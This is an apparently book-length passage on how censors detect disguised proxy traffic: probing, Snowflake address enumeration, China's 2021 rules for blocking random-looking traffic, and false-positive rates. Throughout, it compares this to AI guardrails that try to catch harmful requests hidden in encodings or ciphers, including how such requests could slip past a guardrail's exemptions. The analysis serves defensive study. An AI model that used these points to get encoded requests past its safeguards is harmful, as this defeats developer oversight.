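Developers responded to probing by requiring a secret. A user of obfs4, a successor to obfs3, receives a key along with the server's address, and the client has to prove in its first message that it has the key. A censor who has only the address gets no reply. Replays need a further defence, because a copied message contains a valid proof. The server can store the messages it has accepted and reject duplicates, but a censor can wait 570 hours before replaying one, so the server would have to store them for at least that long. Alice and colleagues recommend adding an expiry time to each message so that the server can safely delete old ones.

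But a server that never replies is unusual. In *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies*, Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow (2020) tested five proxy protocols that stayed silent unless the client knew a secret. For comparison, they collected about 433,000 ordinary endpoints (pairs of address and port) that people on a university network had been using. They probed each endpoint with opening messages from common protocols, random data, and an empty connection. Some 94% of the endpoints replied with data to at least one probe, whereas the proxies never replied.

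That left 26,021 silent endpoints, and the researchers distinguished the proxies from most of these by how they closed connections. Many programs close a connection after reading a fixed number of bytes that they can't parse, and the number depends on the program. Others close it after a set time. Developers had tried to disguise their proxies by choosing this time at random, but that made them easier to identify. Ordinary servers tend to use round numbers such as 30 or 60 seconds, and 82% of them used one of the ten most common values. A proxy that waited 74 seconds would have the same timeout as only 0.02% of endpoints.

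Frolov and colleagues wrote rules based on these reactions that could recognise four of the five protocols, with an estimated false positive rate below 0.001%. In the university data, the rules flagged eight endpoints as using one of those four, and the developers of the circumvention tool Psiphon confirmed that seven were theirs. The fifth protocol, used by the messaging app Telegram, was much harder to identify because its servers never closed the connection. More than 3,000 of the university endpoints, about 0.7%, behaved the same way, and probably few or none of them were Telegram proxies.

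How suspicious a silent server looks depends on which servers it is compared with. The researchers also scanned 1.5 million endpoints at random addresses and ports, and only 1.2% replied with data. Many of the silent ones belonged to firewalls that accept every connection and then do nothing. A censor that probes only servers its citizens have contacted is in a situation closer to the university test, where silence is rare. Even so, Frolov and colleagues warn that a seemingly negligible false positive rate may be too high for a censor when ordinary servers vastly outnumber proxies. They see probing mainly as a way to confirm suspicions that come from watching traffic.

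The developers of the other four protocols changed their software between May and October 2019 so that servers no longer closed connections after a fixed number of bytes. A server can instead give unknown clients a convincing reply. *HTTPT* (Frolov and Wustrow, 2020) proposed a proxy that blends in with HTTPS, the protocol of ordinary encrypted web browsing. This is tunnelling again, so the prober receives replies from genuine web software.

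These defences seem to have worked for a while. In September 2020 the developers of Outline, a popular version of Shadowsocks, reported that the censor still probed their servers intensively but had not blocked them since the latest changes. According to Wu, Sippe and colleagues, probe-resistant versions of Shadowsocks and similar tools remained unblocked until November 2021. The evidence is partly circumstantial, since it comes from developers and users, and Outline had also changed the size of its first packet, which affects the passive test. The continued probing suggests that the censor still suspected these servers but could not confirm it. Wu, Sippe and colleagues think this is partly why China then began blocking fully encrypted traffic on passive evidence alone.

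### Collecting the addresses of Snowflake proxies

A censor can also find proxies by asking for them. Any tool open to the public has to give strangers a way to reach its proxies, and the censor can pose as a user. Snowflake, the Tor tool that uses WebRTC, has well over 100,000 proxies run by volunteers, many of them in ordinary web browsers. A central server called the broker matches each user with an available proxy and reveals its address. Snowflake's designers expected the pool to be too large and changeable to list, and expected that blocking it would cause too much collateral damage.

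Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026) tested both expectations in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*. For 48 days in May and June 2025, two modified clients requested proxies from the live broker, one at most once a second and the other at most once every ten seconds. The clients never connected to the proxies, and they stored only scrambled versions of the addresses so that a leak could not expose the volunteers. Together they found 21,443 different addresses.

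New addresses became harder to find, falling from about 67 per 1,000 broker answers in the first week to about 18 in the last. The broker favours proxies with spare capacity, so it kept returning the same large, stable servers. In the bigger of Snowflake's two pools, the 1% of proxies returned most often accounted for 36% of what the client saw. Ordinary users also depend most on these proxies.

The researchers did not block anything. They estimated what would happen if a censor blocked every address it had seen on earlier days. If a share p of the broker's answers are not yet on the blocklist, a user needs on average

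(1 − p) / p

failed attempts before getting a proxy that works. The estimate assumes that ordinary users receive the same mix of proxies as the researchers' clients.

| What the censor blocks | Failed attempts per user, larger pool | Failed attempts per user, smaller pool |
|---|---|---|
| Every proxy address seen on earlier days | 26.5 | 24.6 |
| Every network in which it saw a proxy on earlier days | 1,349 | 3,014 |

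The figures are for the last day of the study. At three seconds per attempt, the interval the researchers used in their simulations, 26.5 failures would take a user about 80 seconds, while 1,349 would take more than an hour. Censors who block individual addresses also have to keep updating their blocklists, since one that covered 79% of the proxies observed the next day covered only about 65% of those observed two weeks later.

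Blocking whole networks would be far more effective. The researchers found that the 1% of networks that appeared most often contained about 30% of the proxies. Blocking them would cut off none of the 100 most popular websites and about 2.5% of the top million, because 83% of the proxies were on the networks of internet providers, which connect homes but host few websites. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that counting websites leaves out other losses, such as calls and file transfers between people. A country whose residents have many relatives or customers abroad might find those losses hard to accept.

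In mid-June, demand from Iran rose sharply as the government restricted internet access. The number of proxy addresses the clients received fell by 38% in three days. Most home volunteers' proxies can serve only one user at a time, so they were busy and the broker offered mainly large servers in data centres. A censor collecting addresses during such a crisis would learn about the most valuable proxies first. The researchers ended their measurements early to avoid adding to the load.

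They also simulated more aggressive censors. With 32 false clients each asking once a second, the censor saw about 95% of all proxies in 30 days. The damage depended heavily on how quickly volunteers came and went. At the normal turnover of 2.7% an hour, 86% of users' requests failed at first. This fell to 31% when turnover was four times higher and rose to 99.8% when it was four times lower. The simulation leaves out network delays and failed connections, so the comparison between settings is more reliable than any single figure. During 2026, Snowflake's developers limited how often proxies can contact the broker, partly to stop the broker from favouring the same few proxies.

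None of this requires the censor to recognise disguised traffic. Even if Snowflake's traffic were indistinguishable from a real call, its addresses would be just as easy to collect.

### Questioning a model or decoding a request

An AI developer can test a suspect request much as a censor probes a suspected proxy server. It can prompt its own model to explain the text, or put the text through a set of decoders and run a classifier on the results.

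Ensafi and colleagues describe a close precedent in obfs2, a tool that sent its encryption key at the start of each connection, followed by the encrypted data. A censor could treat the first bytes of any connection as a key and try to decrypt what came next. If the result was the opening of a TLS connection, the censor had found obfs2 without contacting the server. The test took little computation and was almost never wrong, because other traffic has practically no chance of decrypting to something so recognisable. Obfs3 prevented this test by having the two sides agree on a key that an observer could not work out.

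To probe a suspected proxy, a censor must reach it and provoke a reaction. An AI developer can probe a model more easily than any censor can probe a proxy, because the developer runs the model and can query it as many times as the developer is willing to pay for, without the user noticing. The user has no equivalent of the obfs4 key to stop the model from answering.

Probing also requires a reaction that reliably separates proxies from ordinary servers, such as completing a Tor handshake, which shows that a server is running Tor. Developers often have no equally reliable test for encoded text. A model's interpretation of the text can be wrong or incomplete, and a decoder only works on encodings that somebody anticipated, as the Reflex-Guard results illustrated. If nothing can read the text, the developer learns little, because it may be a harmful request in a novel encoding or a fragment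 of a data file. Silent servers pose a similar problem, since the value of silence as a clue depends on how many legitimate servers are also silent.

A request that a guardrail cannot read matters less if the model that will answer it cannot read it either, since that model then has little to act on. Testing whether the answering model can read the request, rather than testing a cheaper and weaker model, would reduce the risk of missing a code the answering model can read, but it would cost much more per request.

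A successful probe also gives the censor an address that it can block for every user. Decoding a request helps a guardrail judge only that request, unless the developer adds the encoding to those the guardrail can read. Collecting encodings in advance, as a censor collects Snowflake addresses, would help with encodings that people share openly but not with one that a user invents for a single conversation.

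## Field measurements of how China blocks fully encrypted traffic

On 6 November 2021, internet users in China reported that the firewall was blocking servers running Shadowsocks and VMess, two fully encrypted protocols. Two days later, as the Communist Party's Central Committee opened a four-day meeting, a developer of Outline saw its use in China drop suddenly. The firewall was now blocking these servers in real time, without waiting for the result of a probe. Wu, Sippe and colleagues spent the next six months working out how it chose which servers to block.

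### Random data as a test signal

The researchers rented eleven servers in Beijing (ten from Tencent and one from Alibaba) and four in San Francisco from the hosting company DigitalOcean. The San Francisco servers accepted connections on every port and never sent any data back. Since fully encrypted traffic looks like random data, most tests did not need a proxy. A program in Beijing opened a connection to a San Francisco server, sent one packet of chosen bytes and closed the connection. The researchers recorded the traffic at both ends to see which packets the firewall had dropped.

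When a packet triggered the blocking, the firewall dropped everything that client sent to the same port of the same server for the next 120 or 180 seconds. The researchers therefore counted a packet as blocked if five further connections, a second apart, all failed. The same packet could get through on one attempt and trigger a block on the next, so they sent each one up to 25 times before concluding that the firewall allowed it.

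They then varied one property at a time. In one test they sent 256 packets, each made of one byte value repeated 100 times, and 40 of them triggered a block. All 40 values had exactly four of their eight bits set to 1. There are 70 such values, and the 30 that did not trigger a block all stand for printable characters (letters, digits, punctuation and the space). The test therefore suggested two rules, one about the number of bits set to 1 and one about readable text.

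This kind of inference is easy to get wrong. In an earlier report, based on tests in November and December 2021, an overlapping team (Anonymous, Bock and colleagues) had also found 40 byte values that triggered blocking. They concluded that the firewall blocked packets with less than 70% printable characters and that randomness was not the criterion. Further tests led the researchers to revise the threshold to 50% and add a rough test of randomness. When they repeated their experiments on 16 February 2023, all the revised rules still held. They got the same results from both cloud companies, but every Chinese machine was in a Beijing data centre, so the tests could not reveal regional differences.

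### Exempting the ordinary and blocking the rest

Censors usually look for known features of the traffic they want to block, as China did with Tor's list of ciphers. Fully encrypted protocols have very few such features, so the firewall's designers used at least five rough tests to identify ordinary traffic instead. A connection was exempt if the client's first data packet passed any of these tests, and liable to be blocked if the packet failed them all.

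| Exemption | What the first data packet contains |
|---|---|
| Bit count | An average of at most 3.4, or at least 4.6, bits set to 1 per byte |
| Readable opening | Printable characters in all of the first six bytes |
| Mostly readable | Printable characters in more than half of its bytes |
| Readable stretch | More than 20 printable characters in a row |
| Known protocol | An opening that matches TLS or HTTP, the protocol of unencrypted web browsing |

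The bit-count rule works because random data contains about as many ones as zeros, and so averages about 4 set bits per byte. Most ordinary traffic has fewer, because it contains text or padding made of zeros. The firewall allowed a packet made only of the hexadecimal byte fe, which has seven set bits, and one made only of 01, which has one. It blocked a packet that alternated the two, because the average is then 4. The TLS greeting from version 105 of the Chrome browser averages 1.56 set bits per byte, so it passes.

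The alternating packet also shows how crude the rule is. Its contents are completely predictable, and its Shannon entropy is only 1 out of a maximum of 8, yet the firewall treated it as random. The rule is still very good at catching traffic that really is random. In a packet of n random bytes, the average number of set bits per byte has a standard deviation of √(2/n), which is 0.1 for a packet of 200 bytes. The limits of 3.4 and 4.6 are six standard deviations from the average, so a random packet of that length almost never falls outside them. It is more likely to escape by starting with six printable characters. Since 95 of the 256 byte values are printable, the probability of this is (95/256)⁶, or about 0.26%. More than 99% of such packets therefore fail all five tests.

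The three rules about readable text exempt protocols that begin with words, including common ones for email, file transfer and remote login, but they do not exempt Chinese text. The researchers sent strings of 6 to 36 Chinese characters in two standard encodings, and the firewall blocked all of them. They suggest that such text may rarely appear at the start of a connection, or that recognising it was not worth the effort. An AI developer who exempted anything resembling ordinary language would have to decide whether to include each script, and users of the scripts left out could still be blocked.

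The known-protocol rule looks only at the first three to six bytes, without checking that the rest of the packet follows the protocol, and it accepts TLS version numbers not yet defined. It is also largely redundant, since a TLS greeting would normally pass the bit count and most web requests open with printable characters. It probably exists to save work. In slides for a later talk, Wu and colleagues report that 89% of the traffic they examined at an American university was exempt because it matched TLS. A censor with similar traffic could exempt nearly nine connections in ten after reading three bytes.

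A detector built this way needs no examples of the traffic it is meant to stop. The new system affected Shadowsocks, VMess and obfs4 together, and it would also have caught a new protocol if its traffic looked random from the first byte. By contrast, the classifier tested against CenShaper missed most disguised connections unless it had trained on imitations of the same servers. A guardrail that flagged every request unlike ordinary text or code could likewise catch a cipher that its developers had never seen. But a disguised message would have to meet only one of the guardrail's exemptions to get through, so the easiest exemption to meet would limit the guardrail's effectiveness.

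### The limits the censor set itself

Blocking everything unfamiliar normally causes a lot of collateral damage, and China limited the damage by doing it in very few places. The system examined only TCP connections opened from inside China to the outside, and it judged each connection by its first data packet alone.

The firewall also applied this blocking to only a small share of the internet. In May 2022 the researchers scanned a tenth of all addresses in IPv4, the older and still dominant numbering system, for machines that accepted connections on the standard web port. They sent 50 random bytes from Beijing to each machine, up to 25 times. After they removed unreliable machines, 5.5 million addresses remained, and the firewall did not block traffic to 98% of them. The 109,489 affected addresses were concentrated in a few networks. Of 538 networks with enough results to judge, only seven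 had more than 30% of their addresses affected. Within a network, the censor selected addresses in blocks of about 4,000 and generally covered all of a block or almost none of it.

All the affected networks belonged to companies popular with people who rent servers, where someone would set up a proxy. Akamai and Cloudflare, which deliver content for many ordinary websites but do not typically rent servers to individuals, were largely unaffected. The choice of addresses thus helped the detector identify proxies, because a random-looking connection to a rented server is more likely to be proxy traffic than one to a large website's network.

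Even within the selected ranges, the firewall acted on only some of the connections that failed its tests. The number of attempts before a block followed the pattern expected if each connection had an independent probability p = 0.263 of triggering one. A user therefore made on average

1 / 0.263 ≈ 3.8

connections up to and including the one that triggered the block, so about 2.8 got through first. The probability that n connections in a row all passed was (1 − 0.263)ⁿ. That is 4.7% for ten connections and about 0.05% for 25, so the researchers' limit of 25 attempts would have led them to misjudge a blocked packet only about once in 2,000 cases.

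As with probing, the censor did not need to act on every connection. Shadowsocks opens a new connection for each one it relays, so an ordinary browsing session would soon trigger a block. In one three-week test, a client in Beijing sent the same 200 random bytes about every ten seconds to two San Francisco servers, only one of which was in an affected range. It completed about 169,000 connections to the unaffected server and 33,000 to the affected one, roughly a fifth as many. The other figures predict a similar share, 17%, if 3.8 connections succeed before a 180-second block makes the next 18 fail.

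Wu and colleagues suggest that the censor sampled connections to save computing power and to block fewer legitimate ones. When the researchers triggered blocks on 500 ports of one server at once, about 40% of the blocks lasted only 10 seconds, which is some evidence that the censor's capacity was limited. The benefit to legitimate users is less certain. Sampling cuts the risk to about a quarter for a program that connects once, but a program that keeps reconnecting with the same unusual packet will eventually be blocked, just as a proxy user is.

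Blocking only a fraction of suspected traffic, as this method does, would not work for a guardrail. Someone who wants forbidden instructions may need only one answer, and a guardrail that blocked 26.3% of the requests it flagged would let any one of them through 73.7% of the time.

### The same rules on a university network

To estimate the collateral damage, the researchers applied the rules to copies of traffic at the University of Colorado Boulder, where they expected little or no circumvention traffic. Between July and September 2022 they analysed 1.7 billion connections, of which the rules would have blocked 9.7 million, or about 0.6%. The simulation covered every connection, with no sampling or restriction to particular address ranges.

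Some of those 9.7 million could have been real proxies, so the researchers looked at the first six bytes of each. Six random bytes can take about 280 trillion values, so two fully encrypted connections should almost never begin alike. The flagged connections had only 442,928 different openings, so more than 95% of them must have shared an opening with at least one other. This suggests that nearly all were legitimate traffic in less common protocols. The most frequent opening accounted for 5% of the flagged connections and the next for 4.4%, so two more exemptions to cover them would have removed almost a tenth of the false positives on that network.

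The researchers used the same data to check the rules they had inferred. They added the same 194 random bytes to each of the 442,928 openings and sent them through the real firewall. It blocked all but one, which led them to a second kind of TLS message that they had not known was exempt. This is good evidence that they had found most of the exemptions that matter for such traffic. The test could not reveal an exemption for a protocol that is common in China but absent from a campus in Colorado, or one that depends on anything after the sixth byte.

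The 0.6% estimate also comes from a university's traffic, while the censor applied its rules to traffic going to rented servers. That traffic probably contains more unusual software, and the researchers did not measure the false positive rate there. Because proxies make up so little of all traffic, even with a 0.6% false positive rate, most of the blocked connections would have been legitimate if the censor had applied the rules everywhere. Wu and colleagues think this is why it restricted the address ranges.

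### Blocking and probing in parallel

China continued to send probes during this period, but the new system did not depend on them. In the three-week test, the affected server received 33,119 connections carrying the 200 random bytes and 179 probes, according to the paper's text (its detailed breakdown gives 141). In more than 99% of the tests, the firewall blocked the connection before sending any probe. The server outside the affected ranges received several hundred probes and was never blocked, which also indicates that the probing and the new blocking are separate systems.

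The blocking and probing systems did share criteria for suspicious traffic. The researchers sent eleven kinds of packet that each met one of the exemptions, and none drew a probe in about 170,000 connections to each server. A disguise that avoided the blocking would therefore avoid the probes too. Random packets of 200 bytes drew probes, but those of 2 and 50 bytes did not, so the probing system evidently applied a length rule as well.

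The trigger for probing had probably changed since the measurements by Alice and colleagues. Wu and colleagues found that 45 of 282 packets the censor had replayed in that earlier work would now be exempt. The censor was evidently able to revise its rules.

### A known gap that stayed open

The researchers made the new blocking public ten days after it began. On 13 January 2022 they privately suggested to the developers of several circumvention tools a small change to the first packet so that it met one of the exemptions. The change required little new code in the user's software and none on the server. Three developers had added it by the next day, and Outline adopted a version in October 2022. A second remedy, also released that month, altered the balance of ones and zeros in the packet and increased the amount of data by at most about 17.6%.

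Wu and colleagues called the first remedy a stopgap that the censor could defeat fairly easily, for example by examining later bytes or by checking whether the server ran the protocol that the packet appeared to use. Thirteen months later, in mid-February 2023, developers reported that every remedy they had adopted was still working in China. Outline's developers said the number of servers sharing usage statistics with them had doubled since they made the change. These reports are not controlled measurements, but the researchers' own tests that month also found the blocking rules unchanged.

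Rules that needed very little computation disabled several of the most popular circumvention tools for about two months. After the tools changed to evade them, the censor left the gap open for more than a year, even though the fixes were in public code. The reasons are unknown. Many users may have stayed on old versions, so the rules were still worth running. The censor may also have had other priorities, since it began blocking TLS-based tools in October 2022. A stricter rule would also have blocked more legitimate traffic, and the rules were designed to limit such mistakes.

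The delay matters to AI developers because detection rates measured on a fixed set of disguises don't reflect it. A guardrail that catches 99% of known encodings on the day of the test may catch far fewer a month later, and how long that lasts depends on how quickly its developer notices and responds.

The blocking ended before the paper appeared. In an appendix dated April 2023, Wu and colleagues report that the firewall was still blocking random data on 7 March but had stopped by 15 March. Of the 142,827 previously affected addresses they tested, only about 6,000 still seemed to be blocked, and they expected further tests to show that these were ordinary network failures. The system had run for about sixteen months. Their slides point out that it started two days before the Central Committee's meeting in 2021. The parliamentary session that re-elected Xi Jinping as president closed on 13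 March 2023, and the blocking had stopped two days later. Political timing could plausibly explain both dates, but the only evidence so far is the coincidence. The remedies may also have made the system less useful, or its collateral damage may have become a nuisance.

Whatever the reason, the censor was no longer enforcing these rules after March 2023, so a tool with a modified first packet that worked in China after that date is not evidence about them.

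### Evidence since 2023

Outside measurements provide little information about what followed. Lantern's *China (Great Firewall)*, a catalogue kept by the developers of a circumvention tool, lists studies from 2025 and 2026 on provincial firewalls, the filtering of websites by name, and a flaw that made the firewall leak its own memory. Judging by their titles, none retests the five exemptions. The catalogue also includes a 2025 paper on shaping fully encrypted traffic. In its summary of that paper, Lantern presents the 50% rule as current and says the rules change frequently, but gives no measurement to support either claim.

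More information came from a leak on 11 September 2025, when about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge Networks and MESA Lab became public. Geedge is the filtering company whose code informed the design of CenShaper, and MESA Lab is a research group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to Mingshi Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, the two are closely linked. Many of Geedge's staff came from the lab, and the company's chief scientist is Fang Binxing, known as the father of the Great Firewall.

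Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, rebuilt a working copy of Geedge's main product from the leaked code. They found quirks in it, such as custom random number generators, that allowed them to recognise similar systems inside the Great Firewall. Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the match covers only one of the firewall's three known systems for sending users a false address when they look up a banned website. This function is separate from blocking random-looking traffic, so we cannot tell from the match who wrote the 2021 blocking rules.

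The researchers also found the code to be in poor condition. It had been assembled from several outside sources, some parts meant to be temporary had become permanent, and one update to a database of application signatures caused a core component to restart. Software like this is risky to change, which may be one reason a censor leaves a working rule alone. Nobody has shown that the 2021 system had the same problem.

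Several leaked files deal with fully encrypted traffic. They are known mainly through short machine-generated extracts in Lantern's *Fully-encrypted protocol detection*, so the details should be treated with some caution. One MESA Lab repository contains a "randomlooking check" based on a standard set of more than a dozen statistical tests for randomness, which the lab tried on recorded WeChat calls and Telegram traffic. A specification for a student project requires a prototype with at least ten such tests and more than 50 gigabytes of labelled encrypted and compressed data. These methods would measure randomness much more thoroughly than counting bits, but would use more computing resources per connection. The code and test recordings don't show that anyone has used the repository's classifier on a live network, although Lantern describes it as a production classifier.

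Two other extracts describe ways to handle unrecognised traffic. The first is a database query that flags any user who contacts at least 30 servers within five seconds through short connections in an unidentified protocol. Like the exemption rules, it treats unrecognised traffic as a clue, but it then looks for a pattern across many connections, which the developers of obfsgen warned a real censor could do. The second is a system that groups unidentified traffic by similar features so that new protocols can be named. An AI developer could similarly group requests that no guardrail could read. This might reveal an encoding that many people had begun to use, though too late to stop the first of them.

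The lab remained interested in these protocols after the blocking ended. Lantern describes test code for obfs4's opening exchange, uploaded in June 2024. The lab also follows academic research. Its files include a presentation on a 2023 method for recognising encrypted traffic from packet lengths, and Lantern describes a student report that surveys ways to detect Shadowsocks, including six published machine-learning classifiers. People who build filters may therefore learn of methods that do well in laboratory studies, though there is no sign that they have deployed these ones.

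The leak also contains rare data on how much traffic is at stake. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) analysed Geedge's weekly reports on two mobile and internet providers in Xinjiang from January to July 2023. Foreign traffic averaged just over 4% of all traffic crossing the region's border. They estimate that a few percent of people in China use VPNs, a common type of encrypted proxy service, including state-permitted services. Use may be lower in Xinjiang because it is the most heavily surveilled part of the country, but they think the national figure would still be in single digits even at double or triple Xinjiang's rate.

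Test results from Beijing may not hold for the whole country. *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System*, by Human Rights in China (HRIC), describes separate provincial systems that Geedge built in Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian, all able to identify and block VPNs. Researchers who test from outside can also miss much of the censorship because they have to guess what to send. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) took nearly seven million website names from the leaked files and checked which were censored. Of the censored names, 298,955 (93.7%) were missing from both of the lists that researchers most often use for such tests.

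## False alarms: tests on live traffic and Russia's blocking in 2026

Wu, Sippe and colleagues estimated a false positive rate of 0.6% for China's blocking rules. A censor also needs to know what share of the connections it blocks really are proxy connections, which depends heavily on how many proxy connections the traffic contains.

### The share of flags that are correct

Let b be the base rate, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Out of N connections, bN are forbidden, and the detector flags btN of them. The other (1 − b)N are legitimate, and it flags (1 − b)fN of those. N cancels out, so the share of flags that are correct, or the precision, is

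precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a detector catches every proxy connection and has a false positive rate of 0.6%. If 1 connection in 1,000 is a proxy connection, then out of a million connections the detector flags all 1,000 proxy connections and 5,994 legitimate ones, so about 14% of its flags are correct. If 1 connection in 20 is a proxy connection, it flags 50,000 proxy connections and 5,700 legitimate ones, so about 90% of its flags are correct. Both base rates are hypothetical.

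The detector in this example already catches every proxy connection, so the censor can improve its precision only by lowering f or raising b. The censor can raise b by looking where proxies are common, as China did when it applied its rules mainly to companies that rent out servers, but it then misses proxies elsewhere. Most of this detector's flags are correct only if there is at least one proxy connection for every 167 legitimate ones.

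### An accurate detector on a campus network

Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of disguised and ordinary connections, which hides this problem. In *On Precisely Detecting Censorship Circumvention in Real-World Networks* (2024), Wails, Sullivan and colleagues tested an existing method on more realistic traffic. They recorded statistics on 54 million connections over two weeks on a university's Wi-Fi network in 2022. Eight machines on the same network browsed the web through Tor with disguises such as obfs4 and Snowflake, so the disguised and ordinary traffic passed through the same equipment.

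The existing method was a decision tree that classified connections by the randomness and length of their packets. It caught 98% of obfs4 connections and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary ones. If half of all connections used obfs4, 97% of its flags would be correct. If there were one obfs4 connection for every 1,000 ordinary ones, only 3% would be correct. The researchers think the real share of obfs4 connections is even lower.

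The false positives were also unevenly spread, with a rate of 13% on connections to ports outside the 1,000 most common in the data. Obfs4's developers designed it to hide among uncommon protocols, so a censor would most need the detector to work on this kind of traffic, where it was least reliable. Some of that traffic may also be important to its senders.

The researchers then tuned the detector by hand to the exact characteristics of obfs4. The tuned detector worked at base rates about a thousand times lower, but caught only 47% of obfs4 connections. When they changed obfs4 so that randomness and packet sizes varied from server to server, it caught none. A guardrail developer who reduces false alarms by closely matching a known encoding risks the same result when someone alters the encoding.

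A neural network that used only packet sizes and directions did better. It caught nearly all the obfs4 connections with a false positive rate of 0.29%, but with one obfs4 connection per 1,000 ordinary ones, only 26% of the connections it flagged would be obfs4. It did best on Snowflake's data connections, which last much longer than most traffic of their type, with a false positive rate of 0.0057%. But Snowflake users first contact the broker over genuine TLS. When used to detect those requests, the network wrongly flagged 18% of ordinary connections.

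### Using probes to remove false alarms

Active probing is one way to lower f. Xue, Ramesh and colleagues measured how much it helps in detecting OpenVPN, the most popular protocol among commercial VPN services, in *OpenVPN is Open to VPN Fingerprinting* (2024). They ran a filter and a prober for a week in August 2021 at Merit, a regional American internet provider that serves about a million people. The filter received a copy of the traffic and blocked nothing.

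The filter examines the first 100 packets of a connection. OpenVPN starts with a fixed exchange of messages, and the beginning of each packet shows its type. The filter counts how many different types appear, whatever their values, so it still works if a VPN company scrambles each type the same way every time. It also looks for short acknowledgement packets of identical length that are common at the start and rare later. The prober then connects to the suspected server. Many OpenVPN servers ignore clients that lack a secret, but they close the connection once they receive a complete message and keep waiting if the message is one byte short. The prober can therefore identify the server by sending two probes that differ by one byte.

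The system identified 1,718 of the researchers' own 2,000 ordinary OpenVPN connections, or 86%. It also identified 34 of 41 configurations that VPN companies sold as obfuscated, some of them advertised as undetectable. Much of that success came from the companies hosting obfuscated servers near ordinary ones. Probing many of the obfuscated servers directly did not work, so the researchers also probed neighbouring addresses. For 34 of the 41 configurations, they found an ordinary OpenVPN server within the same block of eight addresses.

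About 10 million connections on the live network were long enough to judge. The filter flagged 75,850 of them, and probing reduced these to 3,638. The researchers found other evidence of OpenVPN for 3,245, which leaves at most 393 false positives, or 0.0039% of the connections. The estimated rate for China's rules is 0.6%, about 150 times higher.

However, 2,580 of the 3,638 flags came from a smart-locker system at an American university that contacted a server every four minutes. Without it, the supporting evidence covers 665 of 1,058 flags, or 63%. The researchers could not classify the rest, which may also have been OpenVPN. The locker system counts as a correct detection because it used OpenVPN, but blocking it would have disrupted the lockers without stopping anyone from reading banned news. A guardrail can make a similar mistake if it correctly recognises that a request is encoded but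 wrongly assumes that the request is harmful.

### Signals that come from relaying

The OpenVPN filter relies on details of one protocol, and the protocol's developers could change them. Diwen Xue and other researchers later looked for signals that come from relaying itself.

One such signal is a handshake inside another encrypted connection. When someone opens a secure website through a proxy, the browser sets up encryption with the website by exchanging messages inside the encrypted connection to the proxy. An observer can't read these messages but can see a short one go out, a longer reply come back and another short one go out. This is rare in direct connections, where the outer encryption already reaches the destination.

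Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues (2024), in *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes*, built a detector for this pattern. It flagged a connection only if it matched two statistical tests, one on groups of three consecutive packets and one on the total size of each burst of data in one direction. The researchers derived the tests from ordinary traffic at Merit, without any examples of proxy traffic.

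The researchers ran the detector at Merit for 30 days in 2023, on more than 110 million connections. It caught between 74% and 85% of test connections made with four widely used proxy protocols. It flagged 0.054% of ordinary TLS connections. For connections in no recognised protocol, where fully encrypted proxies would appear, the rate was 0.44%, about eight times as high. The researchers counted all these flags as mistakes because they expected very few circumvention users on an American network, so the actual false-alarm rates may be slightly lower.

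The researchers measured these detection rates with their browser set to use TLS 1.2, an older version of the protocol. When they let the browser and websites choose the version, only 38% of connections used TLS 1.2. The newer version's shorter handshake is easier to confuse with other traffic, and a detector built for it produced many more false positives. A censor using the more precise TLS 1.2 detector would therefore miss most connections in everyday browsing, though each session gives it hundreds of chances to detect the proxy. Xue and colleagues also warn that a national censor using their method would probably still flag more legitimate connections than proxy connections.

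A second signal comes from distance. A proxy acknowledges a user's data as soon as it arrives, then passes it to the website and waits for a reply. An observer between the user and the proxy sees a quick acknowledgement followed by a later response. The gap between them is roughly

gap = round trip between proxy and website + website's processing time

In a direct connection, only the processing time remains. *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic* (Xue, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold of 15 milliseconds, equivalent to about 600 miles between the proxy and the website. Encryption hides which response belongs to which request, so the paper estimated the delay by finding the time shift at which outgoing and incoming packets matched best.

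In their preliminary measurements, the gap exceeded the threshold about 5% of the time without a proxy and 50% with one. Each long gap therefore makes the odds of a proxy ten times higher (0.50/0.05), while each short gap roughly halves them (0.50/0.95). Three long gaps in a row would raise odds of 1 to 999 to about even. This calculation ignores the correlation between gaps on the same connection, which the detector corrects for.

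For the full test, the researchers visited 5,000 popular websites from five cities, through proxies in Singapore, Amsterdam and Atlanta. They compared this traffic with 102 million ordinary connections at Merit. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught only about 20% of proxy connections. But a visit to a website involves many connections, and the detector caught at least one in 71% to 83% of visits. It missed many of the others because large delivery networks keep copies of popular sites close to the proxies, leaving little distance to measure.

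Signals like these are harder to remove than signals in the bytes. A developer controls every byte a proxy sends and can change it quickly, as several did to get past China's rules. But the inner handshake exists because the browser and the website encrypt their traffic end to end. A proxy could remove it only by decrypting that traffic, which would let the proxy's operator read everything.

Disguising the handshake has limits too. Padding can only make packets longer, and merging several streams into one connection can only add exchanges. A proxy that runs over TLS tends to have a larger first burst and more exchanges at the start than an ordinary web connection. Xue and colleagues calculated that two simple cut-offs on these features would exclude 82.5% of ordinary connections and only 1.5% of proxy connections. If 1 in 1,000 connections used a proxy and a censor applied the cut-offs first,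 about 1 in 180 of the remaining connections would be proxy connections.

The delay signal depends on where the proxy and website are. Obfs4 can add random delays to hide timing patterns, but in the tests this made its connections easier to detect, because it delayed the data but not the acknowledgements. Delaying acknowledgements by up to half a second cut detections by more than half. It also slowed connections, and such long delays are unusual enough that a censor might look for them.

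Developers can still weaken both signals. Merging streams reduced detection of inner handshakes to between 13% and 37%, and CenShaper can reduce it further by reshaping packets. The closest equivalent for a guardrail would be a signal that appears whenever a model works out what an encoded request means. A user can invent a new encoding, but the model still has to understand it to give a useful answer. Finding such a signal may be hard, since Zhang, Feng and colleagues' probe gave no usable reading on genuine ciphers.

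### Combining evidence about one server

The research on inner handshakes assumes that a censor needs to catch only one connection to find a proxy, but false positives also accumulate on busy legitimate servers. If the false positive rate is 0.054% and errors are independent, a legitimate server that receives 1,000 connections has a 42% chance of being flagged at least once. A censor that blocked every server after a single flag would soon block many popular ones.

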